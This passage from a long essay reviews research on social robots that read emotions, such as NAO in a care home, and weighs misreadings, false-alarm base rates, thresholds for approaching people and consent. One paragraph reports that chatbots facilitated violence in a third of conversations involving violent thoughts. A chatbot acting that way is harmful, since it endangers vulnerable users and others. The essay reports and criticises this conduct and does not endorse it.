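| ReSIn-HR without synchronisation | 4.4 | 4.0 | 4.5 |
| ReSIn-HR without emotional adjustment | 4.5 | 4.1 | 4.6 |
| ReSIn-HR, complete | 4.5 | 4.2 | 4.6 |

Chen and Bian report that the complete system conveyed emotion 21 per cent better than the fixed gestures, although the ratings of 4.2 and 3.4 imply 24 per cent. A version without the emotional adjustment scored 4.1, so the adjustment accounted for only 0.1 of the 0.8-point gain. It added nothing on the other two scales, which is hard to reconcile with the statement that the complete system beat every other version by a statistically significant margin. Participants judged the robot's gestures and did not rate whether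 it had understood them or whether talking to it made them feel better.

Lillo, Saracco and colleagues found a larger difference in *Investigating the relationship between empathy and attribution of mental states to robots* (2024). They had 68 people talk to a virtual NAO that was either expressive and responsive to the user's emotions or apathetic. Adults gave the empathic version an average score of 7.5 for emotional capacities, against 1.9 for the apathetic one. About 82 per cent of the adults who met the empathic version said they felt "totally" friendly towards it, against about 30 per cent in the other group. Among the 34 children and teenagers, the version made little difference to the scores for emotional capacities, which were 7.7 and 7.5. Lillo and colleagues attribute this to the younger participants' enthusiasm for any robot.

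The adults may have been responding to the empathic NAO's movement rather than to its empathy, because it also moved as it talked and had a livelier manner. The children's result is perhaps more useful to anyone planning to put a robot in a school. If children credit even an apathetic robot with feelings, their warmth towards an adaptive one is poor evidence that the adaptation works.

People also seem to like a robot that shows it is listening. In *A Robot That Listens* (2025), the robot gave backchannels, the small signals such as "mm-hm" that people make while listening, and chose them according to the sentiment of the speaker's words. The median engagement score, based on participants' facial expressions, was 17 with a control robot and 44 with the robot that gave backchannels. When the robot also used active listening, including personalised follow-up questions, the median was 43, but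 in interviews people in that group described the conversation as more natural and comfortable. Facial expressions are an uncertain measure of engagement too, so the interviews matter as much as the scores.

### More trust, but not clearly better results

Most of these comparisons don't show whether adaptation helps people do anything. In *Trust in Autonomous Human-Robot Collaboration*, Heron and Lau (2026) had each participant sit alone in a room with Misty, a small mobile robot, and try to find out who had taken a missing laboratory robot and where it was. Participants first had to pick one suspect out of 24 by asking Misty yes-or-no questions. They then searched through technical logs, and Misty could offer general advice but did not have the answer.

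The responsive version of Misty looked for signs of hesitation or frustration, mainly in the person's speech and the course of the conversation, and offered help and encouragement without being asked. A typical line began, "I can tell you're frustrated, don't worry!" The neutral version answered questions and checked in briefly after long silences. Heron and Lau dropped five of the 29 sessions because speech recognition had failed in more than 60 per cent of the exchanges in each. In the remaining 24, people who had worked with the responsive robot scored 67 out of 100 on one trust questionnaire, and those who had worked with the neutral robot scored 39. On another trust questionnaire, the scores were 77 and 59.

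Their answers were not clearly better. Overall accuracy was 66 per cent against 60, a gap that could easily be chance. The most encouraging result was on the suspect task, which nobody could solve without the robot. Nine of the 14 people with the responsive robot found the culprit, compared with three of the ten with the neutral one. A gap that size would occur by chance about one time in ten if the two robots were equally helpful. The neutral group did better on one part of the second task.

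It is also unclear how much of the extra trust had to do with emotion. The responsive robot encouraged people in 36 per cent of exchanges and expressed empathy in 13 per cent, but it also gave helpful guidance more often (84 per cent, against 68) and shared in the reasoning three times as often. People may have trusted it because it was more useful to talk to. The system detected frustration less than once per session on average, and Heron and Lau do not compare those detections with what participants felt. So the experiment tests responsive behaviour without showing whether the robot read people's feelings correctly.

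The advantage also depended on the robot understanding what people said. When Heron and Lau left out five failed sessions and adjusted for people's attitudes to robots and whether they were native English speakers, the advantage was about 15 points on one questionnaire and 13 on the other. When they included those sessions, it fell to about 7 on both, and the plausible range included no effect. They acknowledge that leaving the sessions out may have inflated the result. The groups were also small, and assignment wasn't strictly random because replacements for people who didn't turn up took whichever slot came next.

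Even if the extra trust is real, it is only a benefit if the robot deserves it. In this study, trust had no clear link with how well people did overall, but it rose with the share of exchanges in which the robot expressed empathy (correlations of 0.53 and 0.65). Part of that link reflects the difference between the groups, since the neutral robot never expressed empathy. The pattern is still a reason for caution in a care home, because if Ruth comes to trust the NAO for sounding kind, she has no better reason to believe what it tells her about her tablets.

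### Can a robot improve someone's mood?

Faria and colleagues studied mood in ten-minute sessions between a NAO robot and 14 children aged five to eight. The robot chatted, played a copying game, walked hand in hand with the child, learned about animals and then danced. If the child's expressions had been mostly negative over the past minute, the robot paused, started a dialogue and then played a song or danced. This happened with three girls, two aged five and one aged six, whom the system had classed as afraid, sad or angry. All three then showed neutral or positive expressions, and Faria and colleagues say the robot successfully engaged them.

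The study had no comparison group, so the girls might have settled down anyway. Children who are nervous of a strange robot often relax as they get used to it, and the mothers were in the room encouraging them. Someone at a low point is also more likely to improve than get worse, whatever anyone does. The study's main evidence for the improvement is a change in the same kind of facial reading that triggered the song.

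Even if the song did help, that would not show that the robot needed to sense emotion. In the final stage NAO danced for every child, and the software classed 80 per cent of the expressions as happy, perhaps because children like dancing robots. To test whether the sensing helped, researchers would need a second group in which the robot plays just as many songs but at moments unrelated to the child's expression. If those children cheered up just as much, the sensing would have made no difference. The same test would suit most claims for emotional adaptation, because an adaptive robot nearly always does more than a neutral one, and people may simply like the extra attention.

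Chen and Bian, Heron and Lau, and Faria and colleagues did not measure learning or health, so their results cannot show that an adaptive NAO would teach better or relieve depression. A robot could easily become better liked without improving learning or health, or the reverse. For example, a tutor that offers a joke whenever a child frowns might be popular but slow the child's learning.

Precise sensing may matter less than designers assume. Lillo and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which responses that suited the situation comforted people more than detailed recognition of their feelings did. A robot that noticed the dim lamp and offered to call someone about it would help Ruth without inferring her mood.

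### A cheerful reply to a bad situation

*Effects of (in)accurate empathy and situational valence on attitudes towards robots* (2010) tested misreading directly in a video-based survey of 133 people. The situation in the video was either positive or negative, and the robot's response to the user was empathically accurate, neutral or inaccurate. Each participant was in only one of the six resulting groups, an average of about 22 people per group.

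As most people would expect, trust fell when the robot's response did not match the user's feelings. Surprisingly, in the bad situations, participants rated the robot's empathic abilities more highly when it responded as if things were going well, which the experimenters defined as misreading the user.

One explanation is that viewers did not see a misreading. Someone who says "never mind, you'll get it next time" to a friend who has just lost a game understands that the friend is disappointed, and viewers may have thought the cheerful robot was doing the same. Another is that people judge empathic ability partly by how expressive a robot is, and a cheerful robot usually gives them more to look at than a subdued one. The high emotional scores that adults gave to a NAO that moved more, in the study by Lillo and colleagues, would fit this explanation. The result could also be a fluke, since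 it is one comparison among several in small groups.

The two findings are compatible whichever explanation is right, because people can believe a robot is good with feelings and still be less willing to rely on it. A development team whose questionnaire asked only whether the robot seemed empathic might have chosen, for bad situations, the version that got the user's feelings wrong.

A video study leaves out much of what a person would experience with the robot. The participants watched a staged scene in which the situation was clear to them. They had lost nothing themselves, could not answer the robot and did not have to see it again the next morning. A cheerful remark that seems kind on a screen may feel very different to a man whose brother has just died. But a person in the room can also laugh off the mismatch or correct the robot, which a viewer cannot do.

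The design also covers only some of the errors that matter. Arthur's case is close to the condition that pairs a bad situation with a cheerful response, but he is smiling, so an onlooker who did not know about the funeral would see no mismatch. Ruth's case is further from the design, because nothing good or bad has happened to her and the robot would be offering sympathy for nothing. Earlier research may be more relevant to cases like hers. According to Lillo and colleagues' summary of it, people prefer virtual characters that show no emotion to ones whose emotions do not fit the situation. That favours a robot that stays neutral when its reading of a person's emotion is doubtful.

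### Comfort for someone who is not sad

If the NAO turns to Ruth and asks her what is wrong, it interrupts her and she loses her place in the crossword. Other people in the lounge have also heard the question, so she may feel that she has to explain to a machine, in front of them, that she is not upset. This kind of embarrassment must sometimes happen, but the evidence for it is everyday experience, and the experiments above did not set out to measure it.

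People may also start to doubt their own feelings, a less obvious harm for which there is better evidence. *On Being Told How We Feel* (2018) reports an experiment with a skin sensor instead of a robot. The sensor measured electrodermal activity, the small changes in how well the skin conducts electricity as a person sweats. Dread and excitement could produce the same trace. Each of the 64 participants saw their data described as "stressed", described as "alert and engaged", or with no description.

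The description changed what people said they felt. According to the summary in *The Data-Expectation Gap* (Dritsa and Houben, 2025), the negative description increased stress and the positive one reduced it. Participants deferred to the system even though they could test whether it was right. Some overrode their own judgement because they believed the sensor could detect something about their emotions that they could not. In a separate survey of 188 people, many expected this kind of technology to measure their emotional experience objectively.

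Dritsa and Houben describe two more experiments that support the same conclusion. In one, people found a system's random assessments of their mood plausible. In the other, false feedback showing a lower heart rate during a stressful task helped reduce people's anxiety. False feedback can therefore do some good, at least for a while. This counts against the view that misreadings always do harm, and it would also give developers a reason to mislead users for the users' own benefit.

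We don't know how far these results apply to robots. People may find a robot's voice and face harder to ignore than a line on a screen. But a skin sensor seems to reveal something hidden, whereas a camera picks up only what everyone else in the room can see. Ruth also knows exactly why she is frowning, so a robot probably wouldn't persuade her that she is sad. Someone who feels vaguely flat after lunch, and could put it down to tiredness, boredom or sadness, would be easier to sway. So would a person with dementia who had forgotten what upset them, or a child still learning the words for feelings. These are only guesses based on the sensor experiments, though reasonable ones.

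The experiments also point to a problem with checking a robot's accuracy. If the NAO says, "You seem sad," and a resident answers, "I suppose I am, a bit," a developer would record a correct inference, even though the robot may have suggested the feeling. Self-reports are a fair standard only if researchers collect them before the robot names a feeling.

In *Affective AI Safety*, Ifländer, Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues (2026) make the stronger claim that misclassifying someone's emotional state is itself a harm, even if nothing else follows, because it denies that person's subjective experience. They call it "a sort of emotional gaslighting". Their best examples are mixed states. Arthur may be grieving for his brother and also relieved that a long illness is over, but a system that must choose between "sad" and "happy" can respond to only part of what he feels.

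This is a philosophical argument, and the paper reports no experiment on how people feel when a machine misreads their emotions. "Gaslighting" normally means making people distrust their own perceptions, usually on purpose and over time. A single mistaken question, which Ruth can answer with "I'm doing the crossword", falls well short of that. The word fits better when the robot argues, as Fluid-Xpress did with the participant who said she was fine. Her answer was the best available evidence of her feelings, but the robot relied on her facial expression instead.

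Ifländer and colleagues also point to errors that affect some groups more than others. They cite studies which found that emotion recognition systems and language models tend to assign sadness and joy to women, and anger or other more dominant emotions to men, for the same material. They argue that people who repeatedly encounter this bias will begin to censor what they show, or even what they allow themselves to feel. This is a prediction, and it would be worth testing in a place with a permanent robot. A woman who is offered comfort every time she concentrates might well start to watch her face near the robot.

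Some false alarms do little harm, because the harm from a misreading depends at least as much on what the robot does next as on the label. Faria and colleagues found a few cases in which the children's speech registered as angry while the robot danced, when the children were surprised and excited. The robot responded to negative emotions with a song or dance, so the children would have enjoyed even a wrong response.

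### Cheerfulness towards someone in distress

If the software classifies Arthur's polite smile as happiness, the NAO may greet him with "You look great today!", as one of Maxtronics' sample programs does. The 2010 experiment suggests that such a mismatch would lower his trust in the robot. It did not measure whether such a remark hurts, which would have been hard to do with videos.

Designers can also make cheerfulness the default. In Chen and Bian's worked example of ReSIn-HR, the input was a recording of the sentence "Kids are talking by the door." The software recognised the emotion as neutral, and the system replied, "That sounds like a nice scene," with a valence of +7. A lively tone is sensible for a demonstration, but a system with this default will also answer brightly when Arthur says something flat about the weather.

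Other false negatives occur because the system has no label for the emotion. The speech model that Faria and colleagues used has four labels: angry, happy, surprised and neutral. It has to assign one of these to a sad or frightened child's voice, and neutral results can then wrongly suggest that the child is fine. Their facial system did have labels for sadness and fear, but it acted only on the expression that predominated over a whole minute. Some children showed negative expressions for less than five seconds, which the robot ignored, as its designers intended. This rule prevents many needless songs, but it also misses a child who looks frightened for a moment and then hides it.

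A missed call for help is the most serious harm on this side, and how serious it is depends on what people expect the robot to do. If the NAO is just something in the lounge to talk to, its failure to notice Arthur's grief leaves him no worse off than having no robot. But if the staff look in less often because they assume the robot would have flagged a problem, the same failure takes away help he would otherwise have had. The studies above did not measure this harm, so the case for it rests on argument. Measuring it would mean observing the carers as well as the robot.

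A robot that recognises distress correctly may still respond badly if it relies on a language model for its reply. Ifländer and colleagues cite an analysis of chatbot conversations with users who had experienced negative outcomes. In a third of the conversations that involved violent thoughts, the chatbot actively facilitated violence. These users had put their thoughts into words, so the main failure was in the chatbot's response, not in detecting hidden feelings. Because the analysis covered only users who had experienced negative outcomes, it can't show how common such responses are.

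A false negative is sometimes welcome. Arthur may be smiling because he does not want to discuss his brother in the lounge, especially with a machine. A robot that assumed he was happy and said good morning would misread his feelings but still do what he wanted. A more perceptive robot could do worse by offering condolences in front of everyone.

### Can the robot notice its own mistake?

Misreading a person's feelings is what researchers call a social or socio-affective error, because it damages people's view of the robot's social and emotional competence. A sensor can usually confirm that a robot has dropped a cup, but the evidence for a social error is mostly in how the person reacts. A robot that relies on facial expressions would have to detect its mistake with the same method that produced it.

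In *Why Robots Are Bad at Detecting Their Mistakes*, Janssens, De Bock and colleagues (2025) tested whether people's faces show when a robot has made a mistake. Forty people each had six scripted conversations about recipes with Furhat, a robot head with a projected face. Sometimes the robot interrupted, said too much or too little, or made an irrelevant remark. After each exchange, participants pressed a button to record whether they thought the robot had made a mistake, and they reported one in 27 per cent of about 2,600 exchanges. The researchers then trained several neural networks to predict these judgements from videos of the participants' faces.

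The researchers scored the networks by the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a network gives a higher score to a randomly chosen exchange with a mistake than to a randomly chosen one without. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect detection gives 1. The best network reached 0.48. The same approach reached 0.78 on short internet clips in which people looked either plainly confused or neutral, so it could pick up confusion when people showed it.

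People did not do much better with the robot videos. Seventeen raters watched 20 silent clips and judged whether each contained a mistake. The people in the clips had reported mistakes in six of them. The raters were right 56 per cent of the time on average. Answering "no mistake" every time would have scored 70 per cent, which was also the best rater's score. The raters agreed with each other no more than expected by chance. Since the people in the clips had reported the mistakes themselves, the most likely explanation is that they noticed them but didn't show it.

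The conditions may have encouraged this. Participants could report an error by pressing a button, so they had less reason to frown, and the robot never reacted to frowns. They were in a laboratory, probably expected mistakes, and lost nothing when one occurred. The mistakes were also in conversation, not in reading feelings. Ruth might well react more visibly to a robot that wrongly tells her she is sad than to one that tells her too much about onions. Even so, a developer should not assume that a calm face means the robot got it right.

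Words may reveal more, at least when people lose interest. In the Sanbot conversations described by Dragut and colleagues, some of the robot's jokes misfired, and participants gave short answers or changed the subject. A robot can detect both responses without a camera, though neither shows the cause. A short answer from Ruth could mean that the robot has offended her or that she has just thought of a crossword answer. The robot should stop talking in either case, so it doesn't need to identify the cause.

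*When Robots Rate Their Own Interactions* (2026) reports a live pilot in which four people talked with a NAO robot, and then each person and the robot's language model rated the conversation turn by turn. When one conversation turned into a simple game of 20 Questions, the robot's ratings tracked the person's disengagement without any visual input. Another participant asked whether the robot was really the body or just the computer inside it, and whether its memories would last. This person rated the strangeness of the conversation at 4 on every turn and 5 at the end, while the robot rated it at 1 or 2 throughout. Someone who keeps asking interesting questions looks like a satisfied user, but four people are too few to establish how often that impression is wrong.

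### Repairing a misreading

If people rarely show that the robot has made a mistake, it can ask them. Janssens and colleagues recommend that designers deliberately elicit feedback where they need it. The false-feedback experiments show why the wording matters. "You seem sad, is that right?" suggests an answer, whereas "Would you like some company, or shall I leave you to it?" lets Ruth decide what happens without discussing her feelings. Frequent questions would be a nuisance, though.

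The robot can also try to repair a mistake by apologizing. In the recipe conversations, it followed its mistakes with scripted apologies, promises and explanations, which participants often found unnatural, especially when they interrupted the conversation. A long apology for a small error keeps attention on the error. If Ruth has said that she is only doing the crossword, she probably wants the robot to say "Sorry, I'll let you get on" and then stay quiet.

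Some developers have tried to fit the apology to the person. *I'm Not Mad, Just Focused* (2026) describes a live experiment in which a robot delivered items late. One version always gave the same short apology. The other used a model to describe the person's face and posture from video, then wrote an apology to match. For someone with crossed arms and a slight frown, the robot apologised "sincerely" for the "significant delay" and thanked them for their patience. The risk, as the title implies, is that the robot mistakes concentration for anger.

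The apology limits the damage from a wrong guess because it doesn't mention how the person feels. Someone who was merely focused would hear an over-polite robot. Misty's "I can tell you're frustrated" makes a claim about the person's mind, and if the claim is wrong, the person has to correct it or let it pass. A robot can adjust its tone, pace or offer of help based on a doubtful guess without announcing the guess. But a person who doesn't know about the guess can't correct it.

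Repair also requires the robot to understand what the person says. In the sessions where Misty's speech recognition kept failing, the responsive version kept offering help and trying to repair the conversation. Heron and Lau found that this did not reliably restore the collaboration, and they suggest it may have made the task more tiring than the neutral robot's restraint did. After two or three failed attempts, the robot should probably stop and fetch a human.

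In the interviews for *A Robot That Listens*, people who had talked to the active-listening robot were more forgiving of its mistakes, such as badly timed backchannels. This helps the conversation but makes errors harder to detect, because forgiving people are less likely to complain and developers may then count the lack of complaints as a success.

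## When is a guess good enough to start a conversation?

Developers of a care home robot have to decide in advance whether it will speak to a resident when its software classifies her frown as sad. They need to know how often that classification is right, and how the benefit of approaching a sad resident compares with the bother to one who isn't sad. Test scores are a poor guide to how often the classification is right, because researchers usually test the software on a much higher proportion of sad faces than the robot would see in a care home lounge.

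### Why most alarms can be false

The base rate of sadness is the share of the robot's checks at which the person is sad. In a hypothetical care home, the robot checks faces 1,000 times, and the person is sad at 50 of those checks, a base rate of 5 per cent. The software detects sadness at 70 per cent of those 50 checks and raises a false alarm (a false positive) at 10 per cent of the other 950.

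| | Sad | Not sad | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 35 | 95 | 130 |
| No alarm | 15 | 855 | 870 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

If the robot speaks up at every alarm, only 35 of its 130 approaches, or 27 per cent, go to someone who is sad. Yet the software is right at 89 per cent of all checks. (A program that never raised an alarm would be right at 95 per cent.) In general, the probability p that a person is sad, given an alarm, is

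p = (b × d) / (b × d + (1 − b) × f)

where b is the base rate, d the share of sad moments that the software detects and f its false alarm rate. Raising d to 100 per cent would only lift p to 34 per cent. Cutting f to 1 per cent would lift it to about 79 per cent, because the robot would then raise 35 true alarms and only nine or ten false ones. False alarms matter more here because the person is not sad at 19 out of every 20 checks.

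The same arithmetic applies to published results. When Filippini and colleagues tested NAO's own module on posed faces, 63 per cent of its "sad" labels matched the reference software, but the volunteers posed sadness about a sixth of the time. If the reference labels followed that proportion, the module's false alarm rate was about 6 per cent. At that rate, only about 31 per cent of its "sad" labels would be right if people were sad 5 per cent of the time.

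Any base rate for sadness in a care home is a guess, but the Sanbot study offers a rough comparison. Dragut and colleagues asked their 20 participants how they felt before the robot started talking. Nine were calm, seven attentive, three neutral and one surprised. Nobody was sad, although with so few people the true rate could be as high as 14 per cent. After the conversations, three of the 40 reports were of sadness, and the researchers had told the robot to evoke it in two of the 40.

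Base rates also differ between people. If Arthur is sad half the time in the week after his brother's funeral, an alarm from the same software would be right about 88 per cent of the time. The software may still miss his sadness when he smiles politely, though, and a robot with a record of the funeral would have little need for the camera.

### The threshold for acting

To decide whether 27 per cent is enough, let B be the benefit of approaching someone who is sad and C the cost of approaching someone who isn't, both measured against staying quiet. The average value of an approach is then

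p × B − (1 − p) × C

which is above zero when

p > C / (B + C)

If B is three times C, the threshold is 25 per cent, and the robot in the example should approach. If B and C are equal, the threshold is 50 per cent, and it should stay quiet. The first case passes only narrowly. If each right approach counts as +3 and each wrong one as −1, the 130 approaches come to 105 − 95, a gain of 10. If the residents were sad at 40 of the checks instead of 50, p would fall to 23 per cent, and the robot should leave them alone.

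Horvitz, in *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999), derived this kind of threshold for LookOut, a Microsoft program that estimated from the text of an email whether the reader wanted to arrange a meeting. Horvitz pointed out that the threshold should rise when the user is deep in another task, because an unwanted offer is then more disruptive. This is a problem for a robot that reads faces. Concentration, like Ruth's on her crossword, makes people frown as well as making interruptions more disruptive, so the robot's false alarms will tend to come at the worst moments.

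Any threshold implies a ratio between B and C, as Horvitz notes, so developers choose one even if they never think about it. NAO's mood module publishes "negative" once its confidence passes 0.4, and a developer might make the robot approach whenever that happens. If the confidence were the probability of sadness, this choice would imply that a right approach does one and a half times as much good as a wrong one does harm. The confidence is probably something else, so the actual ratio is unknown.

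### A cheaper first move

The calculation depends heavily on what the robot says. If its guess is wrong, Ruth has to correct "You look sad" in public, but she can answer "Hello, would you like to talk?" with just "no, thank you". The values below are invented, and staying quiet counts as zero.

| First words | Value if sad | Value if not sad | Better than silence when p is above |
|---|---|---|---|
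| "You look sad. Do you want to talk?" | +3 | −3 | 50% |
| "Hello, would you like to talk?" | +2 | −0.5 | 20% |

If the robot is 27 per cent confident that Arthur is sad, it is worth greeting him but not remarking on his sadness. The remark becomes the better choice only above 71 per cent, and only if a correct remark would do him more good than a greeting. If a plain hello would help him as much, the robot has no reason to name his feelings, however confident it is.

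LookOut worked on the same principle. It did nothing below one threshold, asked whether the user wanted help above it, and opened the calendar above a higher one. In a close parallel from medicine, *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980) derives two thresholds for a doctor who suspects a disease. The doctor withholds treatment below the first, orders a test between the two, and treats without testing above the second. A greeting is a kind of test, since the reply is usually better evidence than the frown. Dragut and colleagues similarly recommend that when someone in a conversation speaks cheerfully but looks serious for a while, the robot should ask, "How are you finding this conversation?"

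Designers can lower C further by making the offer easy to ignore. If a user didn't answer the question from LookOut's animated assistant, the assistant waited, made an apologetic gesture and disappeared. It waited less time when the program estimated that the user was less likely to want help. It also accepted "not now" and "go away". A robot on a side table can't disappear, but it can turn its head back and stay silent.

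### Checking again

A developer could make up for weak evidence by checking more often if the errors were independent, like separate rolls of a die. Requiring three alarms in a row would then cut false alarms from 10 per cent to 0.1 per cent, but also cut detection from 70 to 34 per cent. About 95 per cent of the robot's remaining approaches would be right.

But Ruth frowns for as long as she is puzzling over the crossword clue. If the software mistakes her frown for sadness once, it will probably do so again a second later, so three alarms tell us little more than one. In the worst case, p stays at 27 per cent. During the two-second wait in NAO's tutorial code, the software reads the same frown two or three times.

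Combining several frames helps steady a robot's guesses. Hempel, Dinges and Al-Hamadi (2023) concluded this in *Sentiment-based Engagement Strategies for intuitive Human-Robot Interaction* after their robot's guesses kept changing. *Proactive Interaction Framework for Intelligent Social Receptionist Robots* (2020) also recommends reasoning over time. But combining frames does not remove a consistent error, such as the Sanbot network's bias towards disgust and anger.

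Speaking at the first alarm makes things worse whether the errors are independent or correlated. If they are independent, 20 checks of someone who isn't sad would have an 88 per cent chance of producing at least one false alarm. If they are correlated, most of the 95 wrong approaches might go to a few residents whose ordinary expression the software misreads as sad.

Checking a second kind of signal improves the guess more than repeating the first reading. Suppose a resident has left lunch untouched at half of the sad moments and a tenth of the others, independently of the software's errors. If the robot approaches only when both signals are present, it makes about 17 right approaches and nine or ten wrong ones, so 65 per cent are right. However, it misses more of the 50 sad moments, reaching about 17 instead of 35. The two signals may also share a cause other than sadness, since a resident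 in pain may both frown and leave lunch. An approach could then do some good even though the inference was wrong.

### Does the person want to be approached?

Arthur may be sad and want to be left in peace, while someone content may enjoy a chat. It is therefore better for a robot to estimate the probability that a person wants to talk than the probability that the person is sad. Horvitz's p was likewise the probability that the user wanted the service. Robots that start conversations often try to estimate this. According to *The Individual-Targeting Assumption* (2026), a review of research on such robots, they treat gaze, distance and facial expression as signs that a particular person is open to interaction. The review adds that researchers have paid much less attention to groups, which is a serious gap for a robot in a shared lounge.

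Hempel and colleagues used a person's apparent emotion and head direction to choose between four behaviours for TIAGo, a wheeled robot. If a person looks at the robot and seems happy, it greets them aloud. If they face it with fear, disgust or anger, it looks away. If they are looking elsewhere, it either makes a silent offer by facing them and raising its torso, or ignores them apart from following them with its head. The silent offer is meant partly for people who seem sad or unsure. Ruth is looking at her crossword, so she would probably get the silent offer if the software chose "sad" and be ignored if it chose "angry". The near tie between those labels would matter much less here than in a system that speaks. The team tested the robot in an early laboratory trial and left studying how people respond for later.

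Kato, Kanda and Ishiguro (2015), in *May I help you?*, observed that staff in a shopping mall walk a few steps towards visitors who are coming to talk to them, but only show that they are available when a visitor's intention is unclear. A robot that followed this pattern in a real mall was less intrusive to passers-by and still started conversations.

A robot's guess is more likely to justify starting a conversation when the evidence of need is closely tied to the help on offer. In *Do You Need Help?* (2017), Brščić, Ikeda and Kanda built a robot that offered guidance to people whose route through a mall was hard to predict, as it often is for people who don't know the way. The robot chose people well, and those interviewed reacted very positively. An erratic path is much better evidence that someone needs directions than a frown is that someone needs comfort.

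Language models can also take account of what a person is doing. Sasabuchi, Wake and colleagues (2025), in *Agreeing to Interact in Human-Robot Interaction using Large Language Models*, tested models from 2024 on 84 situations from public videos and photographs. In the clear cases, models given a picture or a description of the activity did well. They waited while someone was on the phone, and nearly always interrupted if the robot had an urgent warning. A version whose only input was whether the person was looking at the robot interrupted the phone call for a routine update.

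The designs were inconsistent when either choice could be defended. For 25 pictures of activities such as reading or washing dishes, the three designs that used visual information chose to speak in 5, 10 and 12 cases. One design had been told to assist anyone who needed it, and because of that instruction it tended to treat people as if they were seeking help when they weren't. A robot instructed to comfort lonely residents could make the same mistake with Ruth. Newer models may do better, but people would still disagree about whether reading is a good moment to interrupt.

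### How people react when a robot speaks first

People often respond well to a robot that makes the first move, at least when it has something they want. In *A Service Robot in the Wild*, Arreghini, Abbate and colleagues (2024) put a robot with a tray of chocolates in two crowded public places for more than five hours in total and recorded data on 1,777 people. The robot switched at random between waiting passively and extending the tray towards people, who were more likely to engage when it extended the tray. The benefit of a chocolate is obvious, and a passer-by who doesn't want one can keep walking. A resident in an armchair can't leave as easily, and the benefit of a conversation about feelings is less obvious.

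Reactions are more mixed when people are busy. In *When Should Robots Intervene?*, Hriscu, Bo and colleagues (2026) asked 32 volunteers to play a nurse preparing a patient's tray in a mock hospital storeroom. Each did the task once with an insistent robot and once with a selective one. The insistent robot followed them around, offered help whenever they turned or moved, and sometimes asked them to look at it while they were talking. The selective robot kept its distance unless someone asked for it or seemed to need help.

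On a five-point scale, people rated the insistent robot 2.9 for intrusiveness and the selective one 1.9, a statistically significant difference. But 14 people preferred the insistent robot, 15 preferred the selective one and three had no preference. Some who chose the insistent robot agreed that it was more intrusive but liked having company in an unfamiliar place. Participants reported feeling less supported and more isolated with the selective robot. It spoke almost as much as the insistent one, averaging 26 utterances per session compared with 28, so timing and distance seem to have mattered more than the amount of talk. Most participants found the robot's closeness unnecessary and invasive, and Hriscu and colleagues conclude that robots need to take permission into account before they approach.

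Robots that take the initiative don't reliably improve results either. In *When May I Help You?* (2026), pairs of people tried to solve an escape room with a humanoid robot that either spoke up unprompted or answered only when addressed. The robot that spoke up produced far more interaction, but the pairs whose robot waited had the higher success rate, 93 per cent, though the difference could be chance. Introverts and people who had used robots before judged the two versions differently from other participants. *Exploring Human-Robot Collaboration* (2026) describes an earlier experiment in which people worked best with a robot that helped whenever it could, yet most said they would rather control when it helped.

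None of these experiments tested a robot that approached people because they looked sad. They do suggest that B and C vary widely from person to person, and that C depends on how close the robot comes and whether the person can easily ignore it.

### Staying quiet or calling a carer

When a robot's guess is weak, the best action may be to do nothing. *PhysiOmniDuplex-Bench* (2026), a set of tests for robots that work among people, counts it as correct for a robot to stay available without interrupting when it lacks enough evidence for an unsolicited approach. If someone declines an offer, the robot should end the exchange politely without pressing them. A benchmark that rewarded only successful offers of help would favour robots that approach everyone.

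The same benchmark requires the robot to alert a caregiver promptly when it sees a risk of a fall, without waiting for a request. The threshold rule explains the difference. If preventing a fall does 50 times as much good as a needless alert does harm, the robot should alert a caregiver whenever the probability of a fall is above 2 per cent. The risk is also visible, so the robot doesn't have to infer a feeling.

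Alerting a carer to sadness is harder to justify, although a carer can see the crossword and the weak lamp, may know about the funeral, and can look across the room without disturbing anyone. But carers have limited time. If the robot in the invented example checked one resident every minute, it would send 130 alerts in less than 17 hours, about one every eight minutes. Nearly three quarters would be false, so staff would soon stop looking. A robot could group the alarms into longer episodes and send one message for each, but a persistent misreading would still cause a false alert.

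Calling a human has worked for a simpler task. Shiomi, Kanda and colleagues (2011) tested a train station robot that greeted people, gave directions and requested a human operator when it needed help. It requested an operator in 84.7 per cent of the situations that required one, and the operator controlled it for a quarter of the time. The 84.7 per cent doesn't cover needless requests, which would be the main problem in the care home. A robot can also detect that it has failed to give directions more easily than it can detect that a silent resident is unhappy.

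The wording of an alert matters as much as that of a greeting. "Ruth has been frowning for ten minutes" gives the carer something to check. "Ruth is sad" presents a guess as fact and could end up in her care notes.

### Who decides what a wrong approach costs?

Whoever sets B and C decides how many needless interruptions Ruth gets. A manufacturer that counts every conversation as a success will set C too low. A care home manager may think mainly of staff time, and a worried daughter may want the robot to check on her mother constantly. Ruth is the one disturbed when the robot approaches her wrongly, so she has the strongest claim to set C.

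LookOut's users could do this by entering their own values for each outcome or simply setting the thresholds for asking and acting. Few residents would want to enter probabilities, but an instruction such as "not while I'm doing the crossword" would serve the same purpose. Hriscu's volunteers were evenly divided, which is a good argument for individual settings. For someone with advanced dementia, relatives and carers would have to choose, preferably starting with a high threshold and watching how the person responds.

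The robot could also learn the values from people's reactions, as LookOut learned when its users wanted the calendar. But if Ruth chats for a minute just to be polite, the software may record a success and interrupt her sooner next time.

Some people will object to weighing benefits against harms at all, because a large enough benefit to Arthur could then justify any number of intrusions on Ruth, who gains nothing from them. The calculation also treats a public question about someone's feelings as a nuisance that can be outweighed, when Ruth might regard it as an affront that no average benefit can excuse. Setting C very high doesn't answer this, because a higher B would still outweigh it.

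The objection is right about some actions, but others still need the calculation. Any robot that ever speaks first has a threshold, even if nobody has written it down, and a badly chosen one will bother more people. It would be better to rule out certain actions first, such as approaching a resident who has asked to be left alone or naming a feeling in front of others, and to use the threshold only for the rest. Arthur will then sometimes miss a conversation he would have welcomed.

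The calculation also leaves out privacy, because it starts after the camera has read the face. It counts the 95 wrong approaches as harm, but not the 870 checks after which the robot stayed quiet. A resident who objects to being read at all would count all 1,000 checks as intrusions, and raising the threshold for speaking would not reduce that number.

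## Can people consent to a robot reading their emotions?

A resident who minds all 1,000 checks might not mind them if she had agreed to them first. Consent can make an otherwise unacceptable act acceptable, which is why a surgeon may cut someone open. Medicine and research use a strict version called informed consent, in which the person has to receive the relevant information, understand it, be free to refuse and be able to withdraw later. A robot that reads faces makes all four conditions harder to meet, and the problems start before anyone has been asked for consent.

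### The robot reads the face before it can ask

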